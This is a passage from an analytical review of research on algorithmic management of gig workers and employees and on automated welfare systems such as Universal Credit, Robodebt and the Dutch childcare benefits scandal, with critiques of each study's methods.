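The results by occupation suggest that the degree of algorithmic control is a poor guide to how powerless workers feel. More than half of the software developers worked under comprehensive control, and only 10% under low control. Yet in the Canadian survey, crowdwork, which is also done online, was less strongly associated with powerlessness than driving was. Perhaps a skilled developer who dislikes one platform can find clients elsewhere. The surveys cover different countries and years, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

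Older workers faced less control. Among those aged 50 to 65, 38% experienced screen monitoring, compared with 57% of those under 35. Eurofound suggests that older workers may use their experience and reputation to choose less controlling platforms. If so, simply comparing closely and loosely controlled workers would mislead, because the loosely controlled group would contain more people with established careers, who probably had a stronger sense of control before they joined any platform.

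### Studies that measure the control itself

Some researchers have asked gig workers how much algorithmic control they experience and related the answers to how the workers feel or perform. For *Examining the Impact of Algorithmic Control on Uber Drivers' Technostress* (2022), Cram, Wiener and colleagues surveyed 621 Uber drivers in the United States. They distinguished *gatekeeping*, which restricts drivers' access to work, from *guiding*, which steers how they do it. They also distinguished two kinds of stress: challenge, as when a driver sees a bonus target as a chance to earn more, and threat, as when a driver sees the rating threshold as a danger.

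Gatekeeping and guiding were each associated with more threat stress and more challenge stress, although one might expect gatekeeping to produce threats and guiding to produce challenges. Drivers under more algorithmic control were therefore not simply worse off, and feeling challenged presumably requires some belief that effort will help. Cram and colleagues also found evidence against the assumption that transparency reduces the harmful effects of threat stress. This may be because drivers can understand the rule that threatens them and still be unable to do much about it.

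Zhang, Ling and Yang (2026), in *Looking at both sides of algorithmic control and employee well-being*, studied 435 food delivery drivers in Chongqing, China. The drivers answered questions about algorithmic control first, about pressure and support a month later, and about job satisfaction and exhaustion a month after that. Drivers who reported more algorithmic control also reported more time pressure and overload. But they reported more useful feedback and a clearer idea of what their job required, too. The researchers estimated how much each of these four routes contributed to the association between control and well-being:

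| Route from algorithmic control | Job satisfaction | Emotional exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| Work overload | −0.034 | +0.038 |
| Time pressure | −0.038 | +0.046 |
| Feedback quality | +0.114 | −0.047 |
| Role clarity | +0.056 | −0.032 |
| **Sum of the four routes** | **+0.098** | **+0.005** |

Across the four routes combined, algorithmic control has a small positive association with job satisfaction and almost none with exhaustion. On these figures, the benefits of clear instructions at least offset the harms of pressure. However, Zhang and colleagues recruited participants with the help of station managers, who might have influenced which drivers took part or how frankly the drivers answered. They measured each factor only once, so they could not see whether a driver's satisfaction changed after control increased, and they say that their data don't support causal conclusions. They also treated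 algorithmic control as a single factor, so they could not compare the effects of its different forms.

They did not measure powerlessness either. These drivers also had human station managers who gave training and handled appeals, which may have made the algorithm easier to tolerate.

Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, surveyed 464 delivery, ride-hailing and logistics workers in India to test whether the relationship might be curved. They started from the idea that supportive practices, such as training and fair pay, lead workers to feel that they and the platform owe each other loyalty, and that this feeling improves performance and well-being. They then tested whether the strength of these links depended on the intensity of algorithmic control.

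The researchers used machine-learning models to predict each worker's answers from background details such as age, experience and platform. They subtracted the predictions and looked for a relationship in what was left, allowing it to differ between low and high levels of control. The estimated effect of supportive practices on performance through a sense of mutual loyalty was 0.088 under low control, 0.041 under moderate control and 0.092 under high control. They call the moderate level, where the effect was weakest, the "murky middle" and suggest that workers there face restrictions without clear rules.

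The U-shape describes how well support translates into performance, so it doesn't show that moderate control makes workers feel worst. The corresponding effect on well-being was positive and roughly the same at every level of control. The explanation about unclear rules goes beyond the data, since the scale, as Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge, mainly measures how intense the control is rather than how clear.

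Their results also depended on the statistical method. An ordinary linear model gave a negative average effect of support on well-being (−0.052), while their own method gave a positive one (0.094). They attribute the reversal to curved relationships that a linear model misses. But they also estimate that the effect on well-being barely varies with control, so the reversal must come from some other part of the model. Since the sign of the effect depends on the method, it is hard to put much weight on its exact size.

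In *I work hard for the algorithm*, Duggan, Gruda and Ojo (2026) tried to hold the job constant by comparing drivers for gig companies such as Uber and DoorDash with drivers for conventional employers such as FedEx and Domino's. They analysed 6,505 reviews that American drivers had posted on Glassdoor, a site where workers rate employers, and used software to estimate psychological strain from the words in each review. Among gig drivers, higher ratings for pay and work-life balance went with *more* strain, although good pay and free time usually protect people from it.

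They argue that algorithmic control turns pay into a source of pressure, because drivers have to chase bonuses and peak prices to earn it. That is plausible and fits self-determination theory, which predicts that controlling rewards make work feel less self-chosen. But they didn't measure autonomy, and comparing Uber with FedEx doesn't isolate the algorithm, because the drivers also differ in their contracts, in how predictable their pay is, and in whether they have a manager to complain to. A driver who works seventy hours a week might rate the pay highly and write an anxious review just because of the hours.

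### The value of flexible hours

Many gig workers say they like the work because they can choose when to do it, and there is good evidence that this flexibility is valuable. To estimate its monetary value, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, used Uber's records of drivers' hours and earnings to estimate each driver's *reservation wage*, the lowest hourly pay at which the driver would work, and how it changed from hour to hour. A driver's *surplus* is the amount by which actual pay exceeds the reservation wage.

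A driver who can earn $15 an hour might be willing to work for $10 at eight in the evening, when she has nothing else to do. At five she would rather collect her daughter from school, and would need $18 to give that up. On Uber she works only at eight and gains a surplus of $5. If a conventional employer offered her a shift that included both hours, she would earn $30 for time she values at $28, leaving a surplus of $2. If collecting her daughter were worth $22 to her, she would turn the shift down.

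Chen and colleagues estimated that drivers gained more than twice the surplus they would under less flexible arrangements, and that they would cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had to work inflexible hours at the same pay. This flexibility gives many drivers real control over an important part of their lives. They can stop work whenever a child is ill, which many nurses and shop assistants can't do. The software makes this flexibility possible, because a dispatcher with a paper rota could hardly cope with thousands of drivers who start and stop whenever they please.

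Critics overstate the case when they call this freedom an illusion. McMaster University's article quotes Glavin saying that flexibility is often "more of an illusion than an actual, real thing", since customer demand determines when it pays to work. But if drivers had no real choice of hours, their working patterns would not reveal such different reservation wages from one hour to the next. The critics are right, though, that the choice is worth less to drivers who depend on the income.

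The study is also limited as evidence about powerlessness. People who need flexible hours are probably more likely to drive for Uber. The study compares flexible hours with a fixed schedule, not algorithmic management with human management, so it doesn't measure how drivers feel about opaque ratings or automatic suspensions. A company could let drivers choose their hours and still have a person review every suspension.

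The dispute over flexibility and control therefore comes partly from confusing control over hours with control over fares, trips and accounts. The Canadian results and the Uber results can both be correct, because a driver can refuse any job with fixed shifts and still agree that she has little control over what happens to her.

### What a causal study would need

To test whether the algorithm makes workers feel powerless, researchers would need a change in the software that workers didn't choose. Suppose a delivery company with 60 depots, all using human dispatchers, plans to automate its assignments and penalties. It could pick 20 depots at random to switch to the software. In another 20, dispatchers would apply the software's exact rules, including its rating threshold. In the last 20, dispatchers would keep using their own judgement.

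Comparing the software depots with the depots where people apply the same rules would show the effect of having a machine decide. Comparing the two groups of human dispatchers would show the effect of the rules. Without the group of dispatchers who apply the software's rules, the company might blame the software for the effects of a harsh policy.

The company would also have to keep earnings steady, for example by guaranteeing every courier their previous average income during the trial. Otherwise the software might lower pay, and financial strain would again be a rival explanation. But this trial would miss any harm that automation does through pay, so a second trial without the guarantee would be useful.

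Researchers should survey workers before the change and several times after it, using the mastery scale and questions about control over specific things, such as tasks, pay and keeping the job. They would also need to follow up the couriers who quit, because those who feel most powerless may leave first, and surveying only those who stay would then make couriers seem more contented than they are.

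The trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the adjusted Canadian gap, a study needs roughly 390 people in each of the two groups it compares:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 392

The real number would be higher, because couriers at the same depot share a manager and a neighbourhood and tend to give similar answers.

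A cheaper option is to compare drivers on either side of a cutoff that a platform already uses. If a platform suspends drivers rated below 4.60 stars, those at 4.59 and 4.61 are probably much alike, and researchers could compare how much control they feel a month later. But this would measure the effect of being suspended, including the lost income, and not the effect of working under the threshold every day. The comparison also fails if drivers near the cutoff can raise their ratings above it, for example by handing out bottled water.

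Arunkumar and colleagues recommend following workers as platform practices change and combining surveys with platform records of earnings, assignments and penalties. Companies hold those records and decide who sees them. For the study of flexible hours, Uber provided the data through a co-author of the paper, under an agreement that let the company check how the paper presented confidential information.

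## Does algorithmic management reduce autonomy in ordinary jobs?

Across the European Union, employees whose rotas, tasks or performance scores come from software report, on average, very slightly less job autonomy than other employees. The difference is larger for the roughly 2% of employees who work under every main type of digital monitoring and algorithmic management. Researchers have found most of the harm in central and eastern Europe.

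Unlike gig workers, most ordinary employees have a contract, a regular wage and a manager they can talk to. If they also report less control when software manages them, insecure income is less likely to be the whole explanation.

### The AIM-WORK survey

The broadest evidence comes from AIM-WORK, a telephone survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Between October 2024 and January 2025, Ipsos dialled random mobile numbers in all 27 member states and interviewed 70,316 people of working age. The target was 3,750 interviews in each of the five largest countries, 1,250 in each of the three smallest and 2,500 in each of the others. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias et al., 2025) reports the main results for employees and treats the self-employed separately.

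Interviewers measured job autonomy with the usual questions about the order, methods and speed of tasks, and measured stress with a single statement about experiencing it at work. They did not use the mastery scale, so AIM-WORK has no measure of powerlessness.

Eight questions covered algorithmic management:

| Practice | Type | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Software allocates working time | Direction | 24% |
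| Software allocates tasks | Direction | 21% |
| Software awards points or prizes for performance | Evaluation | 13% |
| Software ranks workers against colleagues | Evaluation | 12% |
| Workers must follow automated instructions | Direction | 10% |
| Software can cancel shifts after a low score | Evaluation | 7% |
| Software sets the pace of work | Direction | 5% |
| Software uses customer ratings to allocate work | Evaluation | 4% |

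Digital monitoring is more common. Employers digitally record the hours of 37% of employees and the comings and goings of 36%, often with swipe cards. They watch 14% through cameras, track the internet use of 14%, and monitor the calls or emails of 12%.

Some figures for algorithmic management may be too high. Interviewers asked whether a device such as a computer or phone "automatically allocated" people's shifts. A supermarket cashier whose manager writes the rota and uploads it to an app could reasonably say yes, even though the manager made every decision.

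### What a correlation of −0.05 means

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues first calculated simple correlations, which run from −1 to +1, with zero meaning no linear relationship. Job autonomy had a correlation of −0.04 with both algorithmic direction and algorithmic evaluation, and −0.05 with the number of practices a person reported. The corresponding figures for stress were 0.03, −0.01 and 0.01.

These relationships are very weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which here is 0.05², or 0.25%. If both measures followed a bell curve, someone who picked two employees at random and guessed that the one under more algorithmic management had less autonomy would be right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

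The correlation of −0.05 with autonomy is small but still unlikely to be due to chance. In a simple random sample of 37,000 employees, about the number in the researchers' analysis of who is under algorithmic management, two unrelated measures would rarely show a correlation beyond 0.01 in either direction. The correlation of 0.01 with stress could therefore easily be due to chance.

The researchers describe these correlations as exploratory. The correlations hide differences between countries and industries, and the count weights every practice equally, so an automatic rota counts as much as a work pace set by a machine.

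### From unmonitored to fully "platformised"

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues then grouped employees by which combination of four kinds of practice they work under: algorithmic direction, algorithmic evaluation, *physical monitoring* of where workers are (by camera, sensor or vehicle tracker), and *activity monitoring* of what they do on computers, phones and social media. The researchers call the spread of gig platforms' methods into regular jobs *platformisation*.

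Physical platformisation combines physical monitoring with algorithmic direction, as when a lorry driver has a tracked vehicle and an automatic schedule. Informational platformisation combines activity monitoring with algorithmic evaluation, as when a bank clerk's employer logs her screen and ranks her on a dashboard. Full platformisation combines all four practices.

The table below compares each group with employees who use digital tools but work under little or no monitoring or algorithmic management. Differences are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely employees' answers vary. The adjusted figures control for country, industry, occupation, age, sex, income, time in the job, union presence, firm size and country of birth.

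| Group | Share of employees | Autonomy, unadjusted | Autonomy, adjusted | Stress, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No digital tools | 6% | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| Digital tools, not platformised | 33% | comparison group | comparison group | comparison group |
| Partial platformisation | 42% | −0.08 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| Informational platformisation | 9% | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Physical platformisation | 7% | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.08 |
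| Full platformisation | 2% | −0.32 | −0.30 | +0.18 |

The gap for full platformisation hardly shrinks after adjustment. A gap of 0.30 SD would put a typical fully platformised employee at about the 38th percentile of autonomy among otherwise similar people in the comparison group. Office workers whom software both monitors and scores (informational platformisation) don't report noticeably less autonomy or more stress than their peers, as neither adjusted figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

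Fully platformised employees earn about half a standard deviation less than the comparison group, but this gap disappears after adjusting for the jobs they do and the countries they live in. Those same factors explain very little of their lower autonomy.

Employees who use no digital tools also report little autonomy, even less than physically platformised employees do. No software directs their work, so something else about their jobs must explain this, perhaps a fixed routine or a nearby supervisor. They also report the least stress. In Karasek's demand-control model, their jobs look passive, while fully platformised jobs look closer to high strain.

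The "unmonitored" comparison group includes some employees who are under digital monitoring or algorithmic management. The Joint Research Centre's policy brief *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) describes the 33% of employees in this group as being under neither. But the full report's detailed breakdown puts only 23% of employees in that position, and elsewhere the report defines the group as people under at most one practice. The researchers also left time tracking out of the classification because it is so widespread, so an employee in this group may still clock in with a card. If a single practice reduces autonomy a little, the gaps in the table are slightly too small.

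### How a small average can hide a larger effect

When one group differs from everyone else, the correlation between belonging to the group and an outcome depends on both the gap, *d*, in standard deviations, and the group's share of the population, *p*:

r = d × √(p × (1 − p))

A correlation of about −0.04 can mean a noticeable loss of autonomy for a few people or a trivial loss for many. If 2% of employees have 0.3 SD less autonomy than the rest, the correlation is −0.3 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or about −0.04. If half of all employees have 0.084 SD less than the other half, it is −0.084 × √(0.5 × 0.5), also about −0.04.

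In the AIM-WORK figures, the autonomy gap for each fully platformised employee is about six times as large as for a partially platformised one (0.304 against 0.047 SD). But there are about 19 times as many partially platformised employees, so their combined shortfall is roughly three times as large. If the practices cause these gaps, a regulator who wanted to help the worst-affected workers would start with full platformisation, which covers three or four million people by the researchers' estimate, while addressing partial platformisation would do more to raise average autonomy.

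Even 0.3 SD is a moderate figure, and it is an average, so some fully platformised employees may have lost nearly all say over their work while others have lost none. Group membership accounts for only 0.4% of the variation in autonomy, and adding all the adjustment factors raises this to 3.4%. Most differences in autonomy are between people in the same broad kind of job.

### Which practices matter most

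In *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe*, Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the same survey to examine the practices separately. Overall, algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress, but the size and even the direction of the relationship depended on the practice. Software that regulates how people carry out tasks and how fast they work had the strongest associations with reduced discretion and more intense work.

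The overall correlation is weak partly because software more often sets employees' shifts than controls how they work. Automatic rotas affect 24% of employees, while software gives instructions to 10% and sets the pace for only 5%. A nurse whose shifts are set by a program may still decide how to treat a patient, but a warehouse picker whose headset directs them to the next shelf and counts down the seconds has much less to decide.

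However, the finding about pace is partly true by definition. Someone who says that a device sets their speed will disagree that they can decide it themselves. The answers do show that workers have to keep to the software's pace, whereas they can sometimes ignore a target. But they don't show that the job would be freer under a human supervisor.

Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani also found that several practices together tend to make the outcomes worse. The earlier report by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues contains a simple illustration. These are the unadjusted autonomy scores of employees under different combinations, measured from the average for all employees:

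| Combination of practices | Autonomy (SD from average) |
|---|---|
| Physical monitoring and algorithmic direction only | −0.005 |
| The same, plus activity monitoring | −0.093 |
| The same, plus algorithmic evaluation | −0.122 |
| All four | −0.265 |

Employees with only physical monitoring and algorithmic direction have average autonomy. Autonomy is 0.088 lower among those who also have activity monitoring, and 0.117 lower among those who also have evaluation. If these differences simply added up, employees under all four practices would score −0.210, but their actual score is slightly lower. This may be because each practice makes the others harder to work around. A driver can depart from the suggested route if nobody scores the result, but less freely if a late delivery lowers their ranking. However, the jobs also differ between rows, so the table can't separate the effect of an added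 practice from that of a different kind of work.

The self-employed are a partial exception. About 4.4% of them are fully platformised, twice the share among employees, and they report more stress than average but almost average autonomy. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues point out that some may have chosen the software to organise their work, while clients may have imposed it on others. The same scheduling program could feel less controlling to someone who chose it than to someone whose client required it.

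### Why the harm appears mostly in the east

*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) found that platformisation was associated with worse job quality almost exclusively in central and eastern member states. In western countries, job quality was generally neither better nor worse for platformised employees. The paper argues that labour market institutions, such as employment law and worker representation, prevent the harm in the west.

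This makes the EU-wide figures misleading for almost everyone. If two-thirds of fully platformised employees worked in central and eastern Europe and the rest had no autonomy gap, the gap there would have to be about 0.45 SD to produce the overall 0.30 SD.

Germany offers some support for the argument about institutions. Physical platformisation usually accompanies manufacturing, but it is uncommon in Germany despite the country's large manufacturing sector. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues cite case studies in which German works councils, which are elected to represent a company's employees, limited monitoring and algorithmic management. But this evidence is about how often companies use the practices, while the comparison between east and west is about how employees fare under them. Unions also don't simply keep the software out, since algorithmic management was slightly more common in EU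 workplaces with a union, even after adjustment for firm size and industry.

The contrast between western Europe and central and eastern Europe may reflect different management as much as different laws. In many central and eastern countries, 5% to 10% of employees are fully platformised, and in Poland more than 20% are physically platformised. Companies there might use stricter versions of practices that look identical in a yes-or-no survey. For example, a Danish firm might use a tracking device to plan routes and a Romanian firm might use one to punish long breaks, but the survey would record the same answer for both. Either way, the neutral results across western Europe are hard to reconcile with the claim that algorithmic management inevitably reduces autonomy.

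### How the estimates could be wrong

AIM-WORK surveyed each person only once, so it can't show whether anyone's autonomy changed after companies introduced the software. Routine jobs are easier to automate and offer little autonomy to begin with, which would make algorithmic management look more harmful than it is. The adjustment for occupation only partly corrects for this because it uses broad categories, such as one that combines lorry drivers with factory machine operators.

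Other kinds of selection could instead hide a loss of autonomy. An employer might introduce monitoring because staff have a lot of freedom, for example after they start working from home. Those staff could lose a good deal of autonomy and still report as much as the average employee. The unhappiest employees may also have quit, though AIM-WORK reduces this problem slightly by asking people who stopped working within the past year about their last job.

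Many employees don't know whether their employer monitors them. Interviewers could not detect monitoring that employees were unaware of, and only about half of those who reported monitoring said their employer had told them about it. Suppose the true autonomy gap between monitored and unmonitored employees is 0.30 SD, but a tenth of those who say they are unmonitored are mistaken. If hidden monitoring reduces autonomy as much as known monitoring does, the average for the group that reports no monitoring falls by 0.03 SD and the measured gap shrinks to 0.27 SD.

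Employees' unawareness of monitoring could also exaggerate the gap. Those who already feel constrained may look harder for signs of surveillance, while contented colleagues in the same office don't notice the tracking software. The survey would then link monitoring with low autonomy even if monitoring had no effect. Comparing employees' answers with their employers' records would help to settle this. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues are somewhat reassured that employees report about as much monitoring as managers do in a separate survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

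### What managers report

That survey, published in the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. As Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues summarise it, 79% of firms in the four European countries used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with 90% in the United States and 40% in Japan. The European figure is far above the 24% of employees with automatic working time, mainly because the OECD also counted monitoring tools. The OECD also counted a firm as a user even if its software managed only one department.

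Managers often said that the tools improved their decisions and job satisfaction. This is compatible with some employees reporting less autonomy, because software that schedules shifts can free a manager from a tedious task while leaving staff with nobody to negotiate with. Surveys of managers therefore can't replace surveys of their staff.

Nearly two-thirds of managers reported at least one concern about whether the tools were trustworthy, including unclear accountability, inadequate protection of workers' health and difficulty following the software's logic. An employee who wants to challenge an automatic rota may therefore find that the manager can't explain it either.

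## What do automated welfare systems do to claimants' sense of control?

Claimants in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands have described automated benefit systems as confusing, frightening and hard to influence. An employee who dislikes an automatic rota can argue with the manager or look for another job, but a claimant can't take their claim to another government. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, written statements and public inquiries. It shows in detail how particular people lost control over their income, but not how common powerlessness is among claimants.

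### Administrative burden

An *administrative burden* is the learning, paperwork and distress that dealing with the state imposes on a person. Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey set out the standard version of the idea in 2015, and Bennett, Currie and Podoletz (2024) summarise its three parts in *Universal Credit*. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what help exists and how it works. Compliance costs come from following the rules, such as completing forms and proving that one is looking for work. Psychological costs include stigma, a loss of autonomy and feeling judged by a caseworker.

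Burdens affect control because they make it harder to do something about a decision. A right to appeal is worth little to a claimant who would have to spend three days on the phone to use it. Automation can reduce the burden by filling in a form from tax records, or add to it by removing the person who could have explained the decision. The same feature can also burden one person more than another. A late payment is a nuisance to a claimant with savings, but someone with rent due on Friday could lose their home.

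### Universal Credit's monthly calculation

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. It replaced six older benefits with a single monthly payment, and about 5.9 million people received it in 2023. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs it mostly through an online account.

Each claimant has a monthly *assessment period* that starts on the day of the month they applied. For someone who applied on 25 March, every period runs from the 25th of one month to the 24th of the next. The software starts with a standard allowance that depends on age and whether the claimant has a partner. It adds amounts for things such as housing, children and disability, then subtracts part of what the claimant earned during the period. The tax authority, HMRC, supplies the earnings figure from employers' payroll reports.

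The calculation counts wages when the employer pays them, regardless of the period of work they cover. Suppose the claimant who applied on 25 March could get £900 a month with no earnings, and loses 55p of that for every £1 she earns. Her employer pays her £800 every four weeks.

| Assessment period | Paydays | Wages counted | Universal Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March to 24 April | 26 March and 23 April | £1,600 | £900 − £880 = £20 |
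| 25 April to 24 May | 21 May | £800 | £900 − £440 = £460 |

The claimant's job and hours haven't changed, yet one payment is £440 lower than the other. She is paid every four weeks, so she has 13 paydays a year but only 12 Universal Credit assessment periods, and about once a year two paydays fall in the same period. The resulting £20 payment arrives after that period has ended, when she is back to one wage packet a month and may have spent the earlier two. The harm comes from the timing, because on these figures her yearly total is £5,080, exactly what she would get if the software spread her wages evenly.

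She could use a calendar and the formula to predict the low payment years in advance. But most of the working claimants Bennett and colleagues interviewed said they did not understand how the DWP calculated their payment, and the account shows the amount only five or six days before the money arrives. These claimants therefore cannot predict their payments, even though the rule is completely regular.

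### What claimants told researchers

Bennett and colleagues combined interviews with 44 claimants in Scotland from two projects in 2022 and 2023. They followed 25 of the claimants for six to twelve months, with updates every two weeks. They sorted claimants' burdens by whether people lost time, money or peace of mind.

Claimants lost time trying to understand or correct a payment. One claimant had a monthly deduction of £14.12 that a Jobcentre employee could not explain, and expected to spend a morning phoning people who probably didn't know either. Others taught themselves the rules from Facebook groups and independent organisations' online calculators.

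The financial losses could be serious. A woman the researchers call Fiona, who was paid every four weeks, did not know that she would have to cover her own rent one month. When she phoned the DWP, staff told her to look at her online account, which she didn't understand. She borrowed money, visited food banks and fell £600 behind with the rent.

Claimants described the emotional effect mostly as anxiety about their next payment. A part-time worker at a child contact centre said it was "very difficult to manage life" without knowing what would arrive.

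Errors in the earnings data were harder to cope with than the ordinary swings. Tess's employer failed to report her wages one month and reported double the next. She contacted her employer, the DWP and HMRC, but none of them got the payment recalculated. It was the third time an employer's mistake had cut her payment, and she felt there was nothing she could do. Contingency is the difference that an action makes to an outcome. Tess had seen none in several attempts, so her sense of having no control was probably accurate.

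Such errors were difficult to fix because the DWP would not accept claimants' payslips as evidence and waited for the employer and HMRC to correct the data, which took around two months. The law sets no deadline for this dispute process, which is separate from the formal route for challenging a decision.

Charities, including food banks, helped recruit the participants, so people in difficulty are probably overrepresented in the sample. Bennett and colleagues also had no comparison group on a benefit that officials calculate by hand. Their interviews are good evidence of how the system can take control away from someone, but they can't reliably show how common this is.

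*Precarious Experiences* (Watson, Parnaby and Kharrufa, 2024) examines the website through which claimants deal with the DWP. The Newcastle University researchers interviewed 11 claimants and surveyed another 66 over a year beginning in late summer 2020. They say they did not study automated decisions, which they consider absent from Universal Credit except in fraud prevention. They use the term more narrowly than Bennett and colleagues, since software applying fixed rules does calculate the monthly award. Their findings are therefore about how communication affects people who have to deal with the state mostly through a message box.

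Claimants got alerts to check their online journal that didn't include the subject or how urgent it was. They might wait days for a reply to their own messages, but could lose money if they were late replying to the DWP. They needed a very good reason to rearrange an appointment, while staff who missed one only had to apologise. One person trying to query a payment pressed the wrong button and reported a medical certificate instead. The task then stayed on their list, and they had to ask a doctor for a certificate.

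Watson and colleagues conclude that the online channel contributes to an imbalance of power and agency, but some participants did get results. One had a penalty removed after two weeks, and another found that officials backed down once they received notice of an appeal. A third said that a wrong status "would have gone on forever" without repeated complaints. These claimants had some control, but only if they could keep insisting, which people who are ill or in crisis are often the least able to do.

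### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, the scheme's main method. A royal commission, a public inquiry that the government set up in 2022, found that this averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law, according to the outline in *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

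Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided these totals evenly across the fortnights and treated the results as the person's actual earnings.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13, when she earns nothing. She reports everything correctly. The averaging spreads her annual income of A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, assigning A$500 to each. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150.

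| During her 13 fortnights on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$425 |
| Benefit due in total | A$7,800 | A$5,525 |

The department paid her the correct amount, A$7,800, and now demands A$2,275 of it back. The averaging also understates her income in the fortnights when she was working, but this can't help her because she claimed nothing then.

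Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but the department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten of its clients did, according to Carney (2026) in *Australian Social Services Scandals*. (Terry Carney is a law professor who was instrumental in ruling the debts unlawful as a member of the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions.) Officials also had a direct warning in 2014, when the department compared averaged debts with amounts that staff had worked out manually and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

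The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government initially had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, about A$2,200 per debt, which is a large sum for someone on a benefit below the poverty line.

### Having to disprove a debt

Creditors normally have to prove that a debt exists, but under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove it, often with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia pointed out in its response to the royal commission that the department could have demanded the same documents from employers and banks itself.

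Formally, people had a good deal of control, because they could disprove a false debt with a complete set of payslips. But a person who had worked for a café that closed in 2012 might have no way of getting them. Officials also designed the scheme to keep people away from staff. Carney notes that at one stage the department deliberately left phone numbers and email addresses off the notices. People who phoned could wait a long time, and one recipient told The Canberra Times they had spent hours on the phone with no one willing to listen.

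Only about 400 of the 794,000 debts, or one in 2,000, reached the tribunal. Claimants had to go through an internal review before they could apply to it, and many did not know what they were challenging. Some may have paid because they believed the government's figures were right. These explanations are simpler than learned helplessness, in which people stop trying even where trying would work.

A successful appeal usually helped only the person who brought it. Tribunal members ruled against averaging several times, and the department avoided appealing to the level where hearings and decisions would have been public. One person's success therefore gave the next recipient no reason to think theirs could succeed.

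### Distress and helplessness after Robodebt

The royal commission found that many recipients felt like criminals, and recipients described feeling vilified and worn down. The commission also reported anxiety, trauma, financial hardship and a loss of faith in government. Two mothers gave evidence on behalf of sons who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme. The commission was confident that there had been other such deaths, although Services Australia, the benefits agency, could not supply a figure.

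These findings establish that the scheme severely harmed some people. But the commission did not set out to measure sense of control, and its witnesses were not a representative sample of the half a million recipients.

*Distress amplification* (2023), by the think tank Per Capita, tried to measure the distress by using software to rate the wording of 877 recipients' statements on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Most scores were between 0.001 and 0.01. Nearly half of the respondents reported significantly raised stress, often with anger, and unemployed people reacted more negatively than people with jobs.

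Such extreme scores are less informative than they seem, because the software may partly have measured the topic. Even a calm account of a false debt is bound to contain words like "debt", "wrong" and "unfair". Per Capita also had no comparison group of people who received no notice, or who received one from a human investigator. The report explains people's distress partly by linking the lack of human contact to helplessness, but the researchers did not measure helplessness.

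The paper also reports that people who got notices later knew less about how to appeal. It calls this difference statistically significant, but the p-value is 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference between employed and unemployed recipients is more plausible, because a demand for A$2,000 is more frightening to someone with no wages. Part of the distress would therefore have followed from the demand however the department had calculated it.

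### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and calculates the final amount after the year ends. Parents have to pay part of the cost themselves. During the 2010s the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors, and in January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over the affair.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and officials checked the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of why a score was high, and that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Applicants did not know that nationality affected their score, and they could change that factor only by becoming Dutch citizens.

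Many parents instead came under suspicion because of the childminding agency they had hired. When investigators suspected an agency of fraud, they stopped the allowances of the families who used it. People chose these targets. The Dutch National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 such families in 2017 and judged it disproportionately harsh.

The repayment rule then turned small problems into ruinous debts. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the allowance covers €10,000, and the parents can prove they paid €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. The authority would treat them as having no right to any allowance and demand the whole €10,000, twenty times the missing €500. A proportionate rule might reduce the allowance slightly.

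Appeals mostly failed because the country's highest court for these disputes accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Unlike Tess, who found nobody willing to correct an error, many Dutch parents did get a hearing, but under that reading a judge could believe everything they said and still uphold the demand. Some parents also struggled to obtain their own files, and the authority refused ordinary repayment plans to people it had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence.

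Parents have described years of debt, lost homes and jobs, and relationships that broke down under the strain. Like the Robodebt testimony, these accounts show how severe the harm could be, but not how much of it came from the accusation and how much from the debt. The government later offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each and set up further procedures for larger losses. These procedures have been slow, and in 2025 many parents who had already spent years trying to get an answer from the state were still waiting for a final assessment.

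### Redress that repeats the problem

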